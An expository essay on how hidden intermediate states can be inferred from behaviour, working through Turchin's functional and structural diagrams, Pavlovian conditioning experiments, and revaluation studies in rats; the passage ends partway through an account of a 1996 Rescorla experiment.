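# Inferring hidden intermediate states from behaviour: functional and structural explanations of learned behaviour

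## The conditioned reflex and two ways to diagram it

Inferring a hidden intermediate state from behaviour means observing a system's inputs and outputs and concluding that it passes through some state in between that nobody has observed directly. Psychologists reason this way about animals, and engineers about machines they cannot open. The inference can lead to a functional explanation, which describes the states a system goes through and their order, or a structural explanation, which describes the system's parts and the connections between them. People easily confuse the two because their diagrams often look the same.

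The standard example is the conditioned reflex, which the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov and his co-workers began to study in dogs around 1900. A dog salivates when food enters its mouth. If a whistle regularly sounds just before the food arrives, the dog comes to salivate at the whistle alone. Something in the dog has changed that links the whistle to the saliva, but it is hard to say how much an observer can claim about that change from the whistles, food and saliva alone.

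### Pavlov's procedure

Pavlov measured saliva because an experimenter can count drops much more exactly than he can measure a movement, and because, as Pavlov remarked in *Conditioned Reflexes* (1927), people are less tempted to read human feelings into a gland. A minor operation brought the opening of a salivary duct out onto the dog's cheek or chin, where a small glass funnel or bulb collected the saliva. The dog stood in one soundproofed compartment and the experimenter worked from another, because in earlier trials even the experimenter's blinking and breathing had acted as stimuli. In these conditions a dog could often go an hour or two without secreting a drop except in response to something the experimenter did. Few experiments of this kind on whole, living animals have produced a cleaner record of inputs and outputs, and every inference about what lies between them has to start from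 such a record.

Food in the mouth is the unconditioned stimulus because it evokes salivation without training. In Pavlov's demonstration, saliva began to flow within one or two seconds. The sight of food does not have this effect from birth. Pavlov's colleague Zitovich raised puppies on milk alone, and they did not salivate when he first showed them bread and meat. They began to salivate at the look or smell of these foods only after eating them several times.

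Training pairs a neutral stimulus with the food until the stimulus evokes salivation by itself, which makes it a conditioned stimulus. In one of Pavlov's demonstrations, a dog began to salivate 9 seconds after a metronome started and secreted eleven drops in 45 seconds. It also turned towards the place where food usually appeared and licked its lips. The order of the two stimuli matters a great deal. Krestovnikov, another of Pavlov's co-workers, found that 374 pairings produced no learning that he could measure when the buzzer sounded 5 to 10 seconds after the food, whereas a single pairing was enough when the buzzer came first.

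The learned response fades if the metronome sounds repeatedly without food. The dog secretes less and less saliva, which Pavlov called extinction. In a lecture demonstration, he sounded the metronome for 30 seconds at a time, with two-minute pauses and no food, until the dog took 13 seconds to begin salivating and gave only 3 drops. Twenty-three minutes later, with no further training, the dog began after 5 seconds and gave 6 drops. Pavlov concluded that extinction suppresses the learned connection without destroying it. He also found that extinction can continue after salivation stops. If the experimenter keeps sounding the signal, the response takes longer to recover. So two dogs that do not salivate at the metronome may be in different hidden states, which the experimenter can infer only from a later test.

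Pavlov's biographer Daniel Todes writes in *Ivan Pavlov in 22 surprising facts*, on Oxford University Press's blog, that Pavlov did not use a bell, and he blames the popular story on a mistranslation of the Russian word for a buzzer. Todes adds that Pavlov's own term was "conditional" reflex. The Association for Psychological Science's *Revisiting Pavlovian Conditioning* points out that the first salivary experiments, by Pavlov's assistants Vul'fson and Snarskii, used the sight of a substance and no sound. Pavlov did describe a later experiment in which his co-worker Zavadsky sounded a whistle for three minutes before putting acid in a dog's mouth. Valentin Turchin's diagram pairs the whistle with food.

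### Drawing parts and drawing states

Turchin was a Soviet physicist and computer scientist. His book *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977) uses cybernetics, the study of control and information in animals and machines, to tell the history of life from its chemical beginnings to human culture and science. For this he needed a way to describe brains without knowing how they are built, so he distinguished between two kinds of diagram. Both are directed graphs, which are sets of points with arrows between some of them, but the points and arrows stand for different things in each.

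Turchin defines structural and functional diagrams in *Hierarchical Structures*, the book's second chapter. In a structural diagram, each point is a subsystem, a physical part of the whole, and each arrow is a flow of information from one part to another. In a functional diagram, each point is a set of states of the whole system, which Turchin calls a generalized state. An arrow runs from one point to another if at least one state in the first set can pass into a state in the second. The structural diagram mainly represents an arrangement in space, and the functional diagram a succession in time.

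A generalized state is a set of exact states, grouped together despite their differences. For example, a dog can be barking in an enormous number of exact bodily conditions, with its paws anywhere and its stomach full or empty, and "barking" refers to all of them. Turchin considered the objection that barking is an action, while a state sounds static. A photograph of a dog with its tail in the middle does not show whether the tail is wagging. He therefore included velocities in the state, along with the tension of the muscles and the excitation of the nerve cells that control them, so that a wagging tail and a still one differ even when they are in the same position.

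Because each point stands for a set of exact states, two arrows may leave the same point even if the system is fully deterministic. A running dog, for example, may next bark or lie down, depending on details of its state that the label "running" omits. The definition of an arrow requires only that a transition be possible from some state in the set, which is much weaker than saying that a stimulus brings about a response. When Turchin draws a reflex, he uses the arrow in the stronger sense, to mean that one generalized state switches the system into another, but the reader has to infer this.

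The structural and functional diagrams of a simple reflex look the same, which shows why people confuse the two kinds of diagram. In this reflex, a detector, S, responds to a stimulus and sends a signal to an effector, R, which drives a response. Each part can be at "yes" or "no". The structural diagram shows the two parts as points, with an arrow from S to R for the signal. In the functional diagram, each point stands for a set of states of the whole system. S is the set of all states in which the detector is at "yes", whatever the other parts are doing, and R is the set of all states in which the effector is at "yes". If the system has one further two-valued part, for example, it has eight possible states, and four of them belong to S. The stimulus state leads to the response state, so the functional diagram also has an arrow from S to R.

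The diagrams match because the generalized states are defined by the system's parts, but they carry different information. If the signal from S switched R off, the structural diagram would stay the same, since the same channel would still connect the same two parts, but the functional diagram would change, because the arrow from "detector at yes" would now lead to "effector at no". In *On the Path Toward the Human Being*, the third chapter of his book, Turchin treats whether "yes" evokes "yes" or "no" as the essence of a reflex, which the structural diagram does not show.

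Turchin's second pair of drawings shows behaviour with a goal, and these two are easier to tell apart. The structural drawing is a feedback loop. A comparison block receives the present situation and the goal, and the difference between them determines an action. The action changes the environment, which changes the situation the block receives. Turchin illustrates the parts with an imaginary sea animal that does best at 16°C. One nerve cell fires at a rate that depends on the water temperature. A second fires steadily at the rate the first would have at 16°C. An effector registers the difference between the two rates and expands or contracts the animal's shell, so that the animal rises into warmer water or sinks into colder water.

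The functional counterpart is a plan drawn as steps. Miller, Galanter and Pribram (1960), in *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*, held that some organisation of experience must mediate between stimulus and response, and their basic unit of description was the sequence test, operate, test, exit, or T-O-T-E. To drive a nail into a board, a person tests whether the nail is in. If it is not, the person strikes it and tests again, and the plan ends once the nail is in. This drawing also contains a loop, but it represents repetition in time, whereas the loop in the structural drawing represents a circuit of influences between things. Turchin does not draw the environment as a separate item. He draws only the blocks that take a turn at controlling what happens, and counts changes in the nail and the board as part of those blocks' work. No organ corresponds to the "exit" step. The plan can also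 be made more detailed without any new knowledge of nerves, for example by dividing a hammer blow into two steps, raising the hammer and lowering it.

### The point where whistle and food meet

Turchin's diagram of the conditioned reflex has four points. Arrows run from the food and the whistle to a point U, the intermediate state, and another arrow runs from U to salivation. Because the diagram is functional, U is a generalized state of the whole dog and is not defined as a cell or a region of the brain.

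In Turchin's explanation of the arrows, the food and the whistle keep occurring together during training, and the dog comes to associate them in one representation, U. He uses "representation" broadly, to mean the state of any subsystem of the brain. Because U includes the food, it leads to salivation. The whistle now leads to U even without food, and so it leads to salivation too.

Turchin's diagram has no arrow from the whistle to the food, although people usually picture an association as a two-way link in which each thing calls up the other. He thought his version captured the idea better. In his account, the nervous system treats U as equivalent to whistle and food together, so when the whistle alone produces U, the missing food is included. He called this evocation by complement and compared it to seeing a continuous arc where the page has only a row of dots. The arrangement also saves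 effort, since an animal need not keep track of both food and whistle if they always coincide. But the diagram doesn't show that U includes the food. The same four points and three arrows would describe a dog in which U only passed a signal to the salivary gland and contained nothing about food.

Turchin considered the diagram free of hypotheses and contrasted it with Pavlov's reflex arc, which he classed as a structural diagram. *Lectures on the Work of the Cerebral Hemisphere, Lecture One* (Pavlov, 1924) describes a reflex as a physical route. An outside agent excites a receptor, nerve fibres carry the excitation to the central nervous system, and other fibres carry it to the organ that responds. Pavlov compared the inborn reflex to a private telephone line between two buildings, and the conditioned reflex to a call that needs a connection at the central exchange. He left open whether conditioning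 forms this new connection wholly within the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, or between the cortex and the areas below it, although he leaned towards the first. Turchin's classification is fair because the points in Pavlov's account stand for pieces of nervous tissue, even where Pavlov could not say which pieces. If anatomists had shown that no new path forms during training, Pavlov's account would have been false, but Turchin's diagram would not have needed to change.

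Turchin turned to functional diagrams because he had no alternative, not because of that immunity. He wrote that scientists knew "virtually nothing" about how the brains of higher animals are organised as control systems, and that he could not be certain which structures evolution had produced. He said he would have liked a smoother passage from the concrete to the abstract. He also acknowledged that a generalized state is a set of states that is practically impossible to specify precisely without knowing the system's structure, so the observer has to define it by its outward consequences. This works well enough for barking or salivating, but U has no outward sign of its own, so an observer can identify it only by its place between the two stimuli and the saliva.

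The unknowns are different for an artificial neural network, which is a computer program that turns an input into an output through many small arithmetical steps. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results and passes on a value computed from the sum. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same from one input to the next. The values that the units compute, called activations, change with the input. An investigator with black-box access can only choose the inputs and see the outputs, much like an experimenter with a whistle, some food and a funnel. An investigator who has the program and its weights can draw the complete structural diagram and record every activation, but may still not know which sets of activations should be represented by a point in the functional diagram.

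## The argument for an intermediate state, and how far it goes

Turchin expected readers to doubt that U exists. He had drawn the inborn reflex as a single arrow from stimulus to response, but removing the whistle from his diagram of the conditioned reflex leaves the same inborn reflex with an extra point, U, in the middle. He asked whether this point was an arbitrary hypothesis, and answered that the diagram contains "absolutely no hypotheses".

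Turchin argues that food leads, through some intermediate states, to salivation, and that after training the whistle does too. The two processes must therefore combine at some moment, and U is the state at that moment. Because the diagram includes no assumptions about how nerve cells are connected, Turchin thought he was only describing observed facts.

Nobody observes the intermediate states, but it is hard to doubt that they exist. Pavlov's dogs took seconds to start salivating after either food or a signal for it, so something must have been happening in them in the meantime. These facts are weaker evidence that food and the signal led to the same intermediate state.

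### Where the two routes meet

Two processes with the same ending may meet only at the end. Food and whistle could act on the salivary gland through paths that have nothing in common until they reach it. In that case, the state in which the processes combine is salivation itself, and U is another name for the response. Turchin drew an arrow from U to salivation, so he needed the processes to meet earlier, and neither of his observed facts shows that they do.

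It is also unclear what it would mean for the whole dog to reach the same state by both routes. A dog salivating over food has food in its mouth and a dog salivating at a whistle does not, so their exact states differ. The processes can combine only in a generalized state, so the argument depends heavily on which exact states the observer may group together.

Turchin's definitions allow any grouping of states, and an arrow requires only that one state in the first set can pass into the second. Let P be the set of states that the dog passes through after food, just before it salivates, and let Q be the corresponding set after the whistle. Let U be the union of P and Q. Food leads to U because it leads to P, the whistle leads to U because it leads to Q, and U leads to salivation because P and Q both do. All three arrows are correct, even if P and Q have nothing else in common.

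The same construction works for any two causes of one effect. People's eyes water when they chop onions and when they watch sad films. An observer could let U stand for "irritated by an onion or saddened by a film" and draw arrows from the onion and the film to U, and from U to tears. The diagram would be correct, but it wouldn't explain why people cry. An observer can draw such a diagram whenever two stimuli produce the same response, so it predicts nothing beyond the two facts used to draw it.

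Restricting the sets would give the diagram some content, but a stricter definition of the arrow would not. Even if every state in the first set had to lead to the second, U would still lead to salivation, because every state in P and Q does. One possible restriction is that all the states in U must have the same consequences for later behaviour, which is the idea behind equivalent histories in the theory of machines. Another is that U must be one state of a single part of the brain, which is close to what Turchin meant by a representation. With either restriction, the diagram could be wrong, because a dog might have no such state or no such part.

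*Black box inference* (1998), a paper in the philosophy of science, treats the existence of intermediate variables as testable. It sets out a procedure for comparing models with and without variables between the observed causes and effects, and applies it to a conditioning experiment. If data can favour one model over the other, then the existence of a shared intermediate state is an empirical hypothesis.

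### Whether the state includes the food

Turchin says U leads to salivation because the food is present in it. This is a claim about what the state contains, and it could be false even if the two routes meet well before the gland. In many buildings, a smoke detector and a button on the wall set off the same alarm. Pressing the button puts the alarm circuit into the same state as smoke would, but nothing in the circuit represents smoke. A dog's U could work the same way.

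Turchin inferred that U includes the food because food and whistle had always occurred together. But if "includes the food" means only that U regularly occurs when food is present, the claim is too weak, since the same is true of saliva, and nobody would conclude that saliva represents food. A more interesting claim is that U depends on which food the dog has learned to expect, or on how much the dog currently wants it. Experimenters can test this by revaluation, which changes the worth of the food after training.

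### Whether both routes end in the same response

The argument for U also assumes that the food and the whistle produce the same response. They did in Pavlov's laboratory, but he mainly measured saliva. When the psychologist Peter Holland recorded more of the animals' behaviour, he found that responses to different signals for the same food differed a lot. Holland (1979) reported three experiments on rats in *The effects of qualitative and quantitative variation in the US*, where "US" stands for unconditioned stimulus.

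The first used 36 hungry rats. For half of them, a ten-second noise came just before a reward, and for the other half a ten-second light did. The reward was a food pellet in a recess in the wall (which Holland called the magazine), a food pellet in a cup that stuck out from the wall, or sugar solution in the cup. Two signals and three rewards made six groups of six rats. Each rat also received the other signal without a reward. Each of the eight training sessions included each signal four times. An observer then scored the rats' behaviour from videotape, once in the first half of each signal and once in the second.

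The table shows how often the rats performed each behaviour during the signal for their reward, as a percentage of all observations. Ranges cover groups that received different rewards.

| Behaviour | Light, first 5 seconds | Light, last 5 seconds | Noise, first 5 seconds | Noise, last 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rearing on the hind legs | 73–78 | 24–28 | 0 | 0 |
| Jerking the head | 0 | 0 | 59–61 | 39–42 |
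| Nose or head in the magazine (pellets in the magazine) | 12 | 54 | 11 | 31 |
| Paws on the cup, nose or head in it (pellets or sugar solution in the cup) | 9–15 | 48–53 | 11–14 | 29–31 |

The noise also startled the rats on 65 to 67% of trials, while the light never did. Early in the signal, the rats' behaviour depended on whether the signal was a light or a noise, and hardly at all on the reward. Later, they went to where their own reward was about to arrive.

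Holland concluded that training shapes behaviour in two ways, by strengthening the animal's original reaction to the signal and by adding a response that suits the reward. In his second experiment, 48 rats received meals of 1 to 20 pellets, and those given larger meals spent more time at the magazine and reared and jerked their heads less. The two effects are not completely separate, however. Rats never jerked their heads at a tone that signalled an electric shock, so head-jerking seems to depend partly on what the signal predicts.

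Even the response that suited the reward did not fully match the response to the reward itself. Rats groomed in about 14% of observations just after receiving sugar solution, but never during the noise or light that signalled it.

So whether two routes end in the same response depends on how narrowly the observer defines the response. Food and whistle both produce salivation, but they don't produce the same behaviour overall, so the argument for a common intermediate state fails if the response is everything the animal does. The argument can still apply to one component of behaviour, such as putting the head in the magazine, which both the light and the noise came to produce. But that gives no reason to think that the whole animal passes through a common state. Holland warned that researchers could reach quite different conclusions about learning depending on which component they measured.

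Different responses can also hide similar learning. In *Pavlovian Conditioning* (1988), Robert Rescorla described pigeons that received two signals for food, a lit key and a tone. They pecked the key but not during the tone, which instead made them more active in general. Anyone who counted only pecks would have thought that they had learned nothing about the tone. In the next stage, one new coloured light came before the lit key and another came before the tone. The birds learned to peck both new lights, which suggests that they had associated the tone with food as well. Rescorla also pointed out that a signal can produce the opposite of the response to the thing it signals. A shock makes a rat more active, while a tone that signals the shock makes it much less active. Comparing responses is therefore not enough to establish whether the state behind them is the same.

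### The state that training leaves behind

U is a momentary state that occurs when the whistle sounds and ends soon afterwards. Training must also leave the dog with a state that lasts between trials. The argument for this lasting state is much stronger than the argument for U, though the two are easy to confuse because both are hidden and both come from training.

Before training, the whistle produces no saliva. After training, the same whistle does. Suppose that the output depends only on the present input and the present state of the system, so that

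y = f(s, x),

where x is the input, s is the state and y is the output. A function gives only one value for each combination of s and x. If x is the same on two occasions but y differs, then s must differ. So the dog was in a different state when the whistle began on the second occasion.

This argument does not depend on the food's route to the gland, so it holds wherever that route meets the whistle's, and whether or not the response to the whistle resembles the response to food. It would work as well for rearing in rats as for salivation in dogs. The conclusion concerns a difference between two exact states, so grouping states differently is not enough to satisfy it.

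The argument assumes, among other things, that the present input is the same on both occasions. This input includes everything the dog can sense, not just the whistle. If the compartment smells of meat on the second occasion, the smell might explain the saliva without any change in the dog. Pavlov's soundproofed compartments helped to exclude differences like this.

The other main assumption is determinism. If chance affects the output, the same state and input can produce saliva on one trial and none on the next, so a single difference shows little and the experimenter has to compare response probabilities. Suppose that a dog's state never changes and that it salivates at half of all whistles, at random. One dry trial followed by one wet trial has a probability of one in four, but ten dry trials followed by ten wet ones have a probability of about one in a million. If the probability of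 a response to the same input has changed, the state that determines this probability has also changed.

Even then, a before-and-after difference does not show that pairing the whistle with food caused the change. The dog has also grown older, become used to the room and eaten many meals there. Rescorla's *Pavlovian Conditioning and Its Proper Control Procedures* (1967) discusses the controls researchers use to isolate the effect of the relation between the two stimuli. Without these controls, they might mistake sensitization, an increase in an animal's general readiness to react, for learning about the signal. They might make the same mistake with pseudoconditioning, in which an animal starts responding to a signal after experiencing the food or shock on its own.

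Holland's experiment contains a good control. During training, every rat received 32 noises, 32 lights and 32 rewards. Among rats given the same kind of reward, only the signal that came before it differed. When the noise signalled pellets in the magazine, rats had their heads in the magazine in 31% of observations during the noise's last five seconds. When the noise came without a reward, this behaviour made up no more than 5% of what they did. The noise and the number of rewards were the same, so the difference must come from how the two were related.

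The number of pairings does not determine the lasting state either. Rescorla described two groups of rats that received mild shocks during some two-minute tones. One group also received shocks just as often when there was no tone, while the other received shocks only during the tone. The tone and the shock coincided equally often in both groups, but only the second group learned to associate them, because for the first group a shock was just as likely without the tone.

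The lasting state also reveals a problem with Turchin's description of learning as the formation of new connections between generalized states. In that description, the arrow from the whistle to U appears during training, but by his own definition of an arrow, it was there from the start. The point "whistle" stands for every state in which the whistle is sounding, whether or not the dog has been trained, and at least one of those states leads to salivation. To represent learning, the diagram needs separate points for the whistle before and after training, and the difference between them is the lasting state.

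### Three systems with the same training record

An invented example with three machines makes the two arguments easier to compare. Each machine can receive a whistle and food and can produce saliva. Each has a switch that starts off and turns on permanently the first time a whistle comes just before food. Each also has an internal food state, which food always turns on. The machines differ in what the whistle does once the switch is on.

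- In the food-state system, the whistle turns on the food state. The food state turns on a salivation command, which makes the gland secrete.
- In the direct-link system, the whistle turns on the salivation command without turning on the food state. Food still acts on the command through the food state.
- In the separate-routes system, there is no shared command. The food state drives the gland through one line, and the whistle drives it through another.

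We assume that every route takes the same time, so the delay before salivation can't be used to tell the machines apart. The table lists what turns on inside each machine between the stimulus and the gland in each of four trials.

| Trial | Stimulus | Saliva, in all three | Food-state system | Direct-link system | Separate-routes system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whistle | No | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
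| 2 | Food | Yes | Food state, command | Food state, command | Food state, food line |
| 3 | Whistle, then food | Yes | Food state, command | Food state, command | Food state, food line |
| 4 | Whistle | Yes | Food state, command | Command | Whistle line |

The records would also match for any other sequence of whistles and meals. All three machines salivate if there is food, or if the whistle sounds while the switch is on, and the same event turns the switch on in each. Further training trials therefore could not distinguish them.

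An observer following Turchin's argument would draw U in all three cases. This would be right for the food-state system, where U would include the food, as he claimed. The direct-link system also has a shared state, but it is only a command to salivate. In the separate-routes system, the routes share nothing before the gland, but an observer could still define U as "the food line or the whistle line is on" and draw every arrow correctly.

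The same whistle produced no saliva on trial 1 but did on trial 4, so something must have changed in between. This conclusion is correct for all three machines, because the switch was on by trial 4. But we cannot infer from this argument what the switch connects the whistle to.

Turchin accepted that many differently organised devices could carry out the same functional diagram. But the food-state and direct-link systems differ in more than their organisation, because on trial 4 the food-state system passes through a state that the direct-link system skips. A functional diagram with narrowly defined points would therefore be different for each, so avoiding claims about wiring was not enough to make the diagram free of hypotheses.

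An experimenter cannot tell the machines apart just by presenting more whistles and meals. Revaluation could distinguish the food-state system from the other two, provided that a food state for unattractive food no longer turns on the command. The whistle would then stop producing saliva in the food-state system but not in the others. To distinguish the direct-link system from the separate-routes system, the experimenter has to interfere inside the machine, for instance by disabling whatever turns on just before the gland when the whistle sounds. In the direct-link system this is the command, so food would stop producing saliva too. In the separate-routes system it is the whistle's own line, so food would still produce saliva. Statisticians face a similar problem when several versions of a model with hidden variables fit the same data equally well, and *Intervention and Identifiability in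 Latent Variable Modelling* (Romeijn and Williamson, 2018) examines how interventions can help to resolve it.

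## Behavioural tests of what the intermediate state contains

The food-state and direct-link machines correspond to two theories of animal learning that psychologists debated for much of the twentieth century. In the first theory, training links the whistle to a representation of the food (a stimulus-stimulus association), so the whistle activates that representation, which makes the dog salivate. In the second, training links the whistle directly to salivation (a stimulus-response association). Food helps create this link but isn't part of it.

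Edward Thorndike, Edwin Guthrie and Clark Hull favoured stimulus-response associations. Edward Tolman, their best-known opponent, thought animals learn how the things around them are related. Kenneth Spence, who sided with Hull, compared the two positions in a 1948 address. He could easily imagine animals forming both kinds of association but thought the evidence favoured stimulus-response learning in most cases.

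Much of the dispute was about what a reward does. Thorndike thought that reward stamps in a link between a stimulus and a response. On this view, the response shouldn't change if the reward later becomes worthless. But if the reward is one end of the link, the response should depend strongly on the reward's current value.

Psychologists needed new tests because both theories fit ordinary training equally well. For example, a rat in a T-shaped maze may reach food on the east side of the room by turning right at the junction. It could have learned to turn right or to go east, and further trials in the same maze won't show which. If the experimenter rotates the maze by 180 degrees, a right turn leads west, so the rat's choice is evidence of which it learned. Tests of conditioning also have to separate things that normally occur together.

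### Responses without stimuli and stimuli without responses

In 1935 the psychologist R. B. Loucks tried to produce a response without an unconditioned stimulus, such as a shock to the leg. He sounded a buzzer and then electrically stimulated a dog's motor cortex, a part of the brain that controls movement, to move one of its legs. He presumed that no other stimulus came before the movement. The dog should have learned to move its leg at the buzzer if a stimulus and a response only have to occur together, but should have learned nothing if the buzzer must be associated with another stimulus.

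In *Conditioned Responses to Cortical Stimulation*, Mogenson (1958) reports that none of Loucks's three dogs learned the movement in over 600 trials. Loucks then made two other dogs hungry and fed them after each trial, and they learned it readily. Mogenson compares this second procedure to training an animal to act for a reward, except that the experimenter forced the first movements.

Spence accepted that pairing alone had failed, but he thought a stimulus-response theory based on reward could explain both results. A shock to the leg hurts, and the end of the pain rewards the movement. Stimulating the cortex moves the leg without causing pain, so nothing rewards the dog until the experimenter adds food. On this reading, the experiments count against Guthrie's view that learning requires only that a stimulus and a response coincide, but not against Hull's view that it also requires a reward.

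Mogenson considers two other possible reasons for the first result. Direct stimulation of the motor cortex may differ too much from normal brain activity for learning to occur. The dogs may also have hidden a learned movement by bracing themselves against the forced one, although Loucks's dogs showed no sign of resisting.

Robert Doty and Corneliu Giurgea, in a chapter of *Brain Mechanisms and Learning*, suspected that Loucks had run his trials too close together. Loucks usually left 30 to 60 seconds between trials, and never more than two minutes. Doty and Giurgea left three to five minutes, and paired stimulation of the motor area with stimulation at the back of the brain, which at first had no visible effect. Eventually, stimulating the back of the brain evoked a similar movement by itself. When they cut the interval to two minutes, the learned movement disappeared in most of the dogs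 they tested. But later researchers questioned whether experiments of this kind worked without reward, since a dog might learn to shift its posture so that the forced movement unbalanced it less.

Other experimenters instead blocked the response during training. In 1938 G. Finch trained dogs under atropine, a drug that stops the salivary glands from secreting. In experiments of this kind, animals typically responded substantially once the block was gone, so an animal does not need to perform a response to learn it. But few stimulus-response theorists thought the link was in the gland. The dog's brain could still have issued a command to salivate during training, and the whistle could have become linked to that command.

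### Pairing two neutral stimuli

A better way to minimise the response is to pair two stimuli that evoke little response. W. J. Brogden reported this procedure, called sensory preconditioning, in 1939. An experimenter might first present a light followed by a tone, with no food or shock, and then present the tone without the light and follow it with a shock. Finally, the experimenter presents the light, which has never been paired with a shock. Animals typically respond to the light too, and hundreds of experiments have produced evidence of this kind of learning.

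The simplest explanation is that the animal forms two associations and combines them during the test. The light activates a representation of the tone, which then produces fear. The first association forms before the tone has any importance, so it seems to require neither reward nor an obvious learned response.

Stimulus-response theorists replied that the rat might be making a response that nobody had noticed. Suppose a rat turns its head slightly towards the tone. In the first stage, the light comes to evoke this head turn. In the second stage, the rat feels its head turn just before the shock, and this feeling becomes linked to its reaction to the shock. In the test, the light makes the rat turn its head, and the feeling of turning produces fear. Every link in this explanation runs from a stimulus to a response, and the only additional stimulus comes from the rat's own movement. Such movements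 are often hard to observe, so researchers found the explanation hard to confirm or refute.

Another explanation is that the link between light and shock forms in the second stage. The tone reminds the animal of the light just before the shock arrives, so the animal associates the shock with the light even though the light is absent. In 1996 Jasper Ward-Robinson and Geoffrey Hall reversed the order of the two neutral stimuli, so that the one they would later test came second. This order suits the second-stage explanation, because the first stimulus can then call up the second just before the shock. The animals still responded substantially in the test, which made the explanation more plausible. In an experiment with people in 1947, Brogden found that some participants responded because the tested stimulus reminded them of the other one, while others claimed that the tested stimulus had actually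 occurred with the unconditioned stimulus.

Both explanations require one stimulus to activate a representation of another, which was the main point in dispute. They differ over when the animal makes the connection. Neither shows what happens when a dog hears a whistle before food, because an animal that can associate two neutral stimuli may still learn a direct link from whistle to salivation when there is a reward.

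### Changing the worth of the food

To find out what ordinary training produces, an experimenter has to finish the training before testing what the animal has learned. One early method was to swap the reward. In 1928 M. H. Elliott trained rats to run through a maze for bran mash and then replaced it with sunflower seeds, which they liked less. The rats ate the seeds but then ran worse than rats that had received seeds from the start. This suggests they had expected bran. But Elliott didn't try the opposite change, so the rats may have been reacting only to a worse reward.

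Revaluation avoids this problem by leaving the new reward out of the test. The experimenter first pairs the whistle with food until the animal responds to the whistle. The experimenter then changes the food's value without sounding the whistle, for example by making the animal ill after it eats. Finally, the experimenter sounds the whistle again with no food present.

As with the food-state machine, a drop in responding suggests that the whistle acts through a representation of the food. The drop should appear the first time the animal hears the whistle again, because the middle stage did not include the whistle and so could not have weakened a direct link.

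Karl Zener and H. G. McCurdy tried this with dogs in 1939. They paired each of two signals with a different flavour of biscuit, then let the dogs eat their fill of one flavour. The dogs responded much less energetically to the signal for that biscuit. However, they still received biscuits during the test, so they could have learned then that one signal now led to a less attractive reward.

In an experiment published in 1973, Robert Rescorla used a loud noise instead of food. Rats first learned to fear a signal for the noise. He then presented the noise by itself until they had become used to it, and their fear of the signal decreased too. The following year, he reported that rats trained to fear a signal for a shock became more afraid of the signal after they received stronger shocks.

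But repeated exposure may reduce fear for another reason. In *The effects of separate presentations of the US on conditioned suppression*, Randich and Rescorla (1981) trained rats with a three-minute noise that ended in a shock. Rats that received two more shocks of the same strength shortly before the test feared the noise less than rats that received none. The reduction was larger when the extra shocks came just before the test than when they came the day before. A recent shock can therefore temporarily suppress a learned response, which could account for some of the effect of habituation.

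Randich and Rescorla found a more lasting change when they varied the strength of the extra shocks. The training shocks had been 0.5 milliamps. A day after extra shocks of only 0.23 milliamps, rats were still less afraid of the noise than the other groups were. Extra shocks of 0.5 or 1 milliamp did not produce this delayed reduction in fear. This pattern fits revaluation better than a brief effect of any recent shock, since only the weaker shocks gave the rats reason to think the danger was milder.

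Peter Holland and Rescorla extended the method to food in 1975. They paired a tone with food pellets and then devalued the pellets in one of two ways. Some rats ate until they no longer wanted the pellets. Others received the pellets together with high-speed rotation, which makes rats motion-sick. Both groups responded less to the tone afterwards. The effect was modest, but the comparison groups make it informative. The comparison rats for satiation had not eaten their fill. Those for rotation received food and rotation separately, so they had the same unpleasant experience without associating it with the food.

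In another control group, the tone had signalled a different signal for food instead of the food itself. Neither treatment reduced these rats' response to the tone. If satiation or sickness had just made rats sluggish or less able to respond to tones, this group should have responded less too.

### The stimulus-response explanation of revaluation

Revaluation did not settle the dispute immediately, partly because an early experiment by Tolman had failed. In 1933 he trained rats to choose between black and white curtains, one of which led to a box with food. He then placed the rats directly in the food box and shocked them. If they had learned where the curtain led, they should have refused to go through it. Instead, Tolman reported, each rat "immediately dashed off gaily and just as usual" into the box where it had been shocked.

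Neal Miller answered in 1935 with a stimulus-response theory that could explain revaluation. A rat makes distinctive movements when it reaches a reward, such as chewing, and it may begin to make small versions of them on the way. These small movements produce sensations, and if a shock follows the sensations in the food box, the rat's reaction to the shock becomes linked to them. When the rat returns to the start of the alley, it makes the same small movements, feels them, and starts to react as if to a shock. This reaction interferes with running even though the rat has no representation of the food or of what happened in the box.

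Miller built two reward boxes. Rats entered one by climbing and turning sharply right, and the other by going straight in and turning sharply left. As he had predicted, rats ran less readily after a shock in the box at the end of their usual alley than after a shock in the other box. Harry Fowler and Miller later found that rats slowed down after shocks to their front feet, which had made them jump back, and sped up after shocks to their hind feet, which had made them leap forward. It's hard to explain the increase in speed by saying that the rats expected something worse in the box.

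Under Miller's theory, a drop in responding after revaluation is not enough to establish a stimulus-stimulus association, because the altered link could run through the animal's own movements. A response that the animal had no opportunity to link to the signal would be more convincing evidence.

Kerfoot, Agarwal, Lee and Holland tested what the intermediate state contains in 2007 by observing rats' mouths. They delivered sugar solution through a tube, so the rats did not have to approach a cup or learn to drink from it. In a single session, some rats heard a tone with each delivery. One group of these rats then received sugar solution without the tone, followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which made them ill. Another group received the sugar solution and the injection on separate days. Control rats had received the tone and sugar solution separately during the original training.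 In the test, all the rats heard the tone and received plain water.

Rats that had received the sugar solution and injection on separate days licked and made other movements that rats make when they like a taste. Rats that had become ill after the sugar solution made no more of these movements than the control rats. They also gaped more than either of the other groups, and gaping is how rats react to tastes they have learned to avoid. These rats had never gaped at the tone or the sugar solution before. They had liked the solution whenever they tasted it, and they didn't taste it again after becoming ill.

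A direct link from the tone to a response could explain why the rats kept licking, and Miller's theory could perhaps explain why they licked less. Neither explains why they gaped, because they had no chance during training to link gaping to the tone or to the sensations of licking. If the tone activated a representation of the sugar's taste, the rats would gape as they now would at the sugar itself. The gaping is some of the best behavioural evidence that the state between signal and response can include a representation of the food.

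### Which food the state includes

A rat that seems to expect a particular food may only want to eat, so showing that its state is more specific requires at least two foods. In 2007 Galarce, Crombag and Holland trained rats with one sound for a sugar solution and another for a solution of maltodextrin, a carbohydrate made from starch. They then paired one of the foods with illness. Afterwards, the sound for that food produced fewer visits to the food cup than the other sound did. This difference persisted whichever food was in the cup during the test, so the rats' response depended on the food that the sound had signalled.

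Revaluation can also uncover associations that no longer match an animal's current reward. Rescorla (1996), in *Response-outcome associations remain functional through interference treatments*, studied instrumental learning, in which an animal's action produces a reward. For eight days, 16 rats pressed a lever for one reward and pulled a chain for another, with food pellets and a sugar solution as the two rewards. For the next eight days, both actions earned a third reward, a carbohydrate solution. Rescorla then devalued either the pellets or the sugar solution by pairing it with illness. By the end of this treatment, rats that had become ill after pellets left an average of 4.3 out of 5 uneaten.

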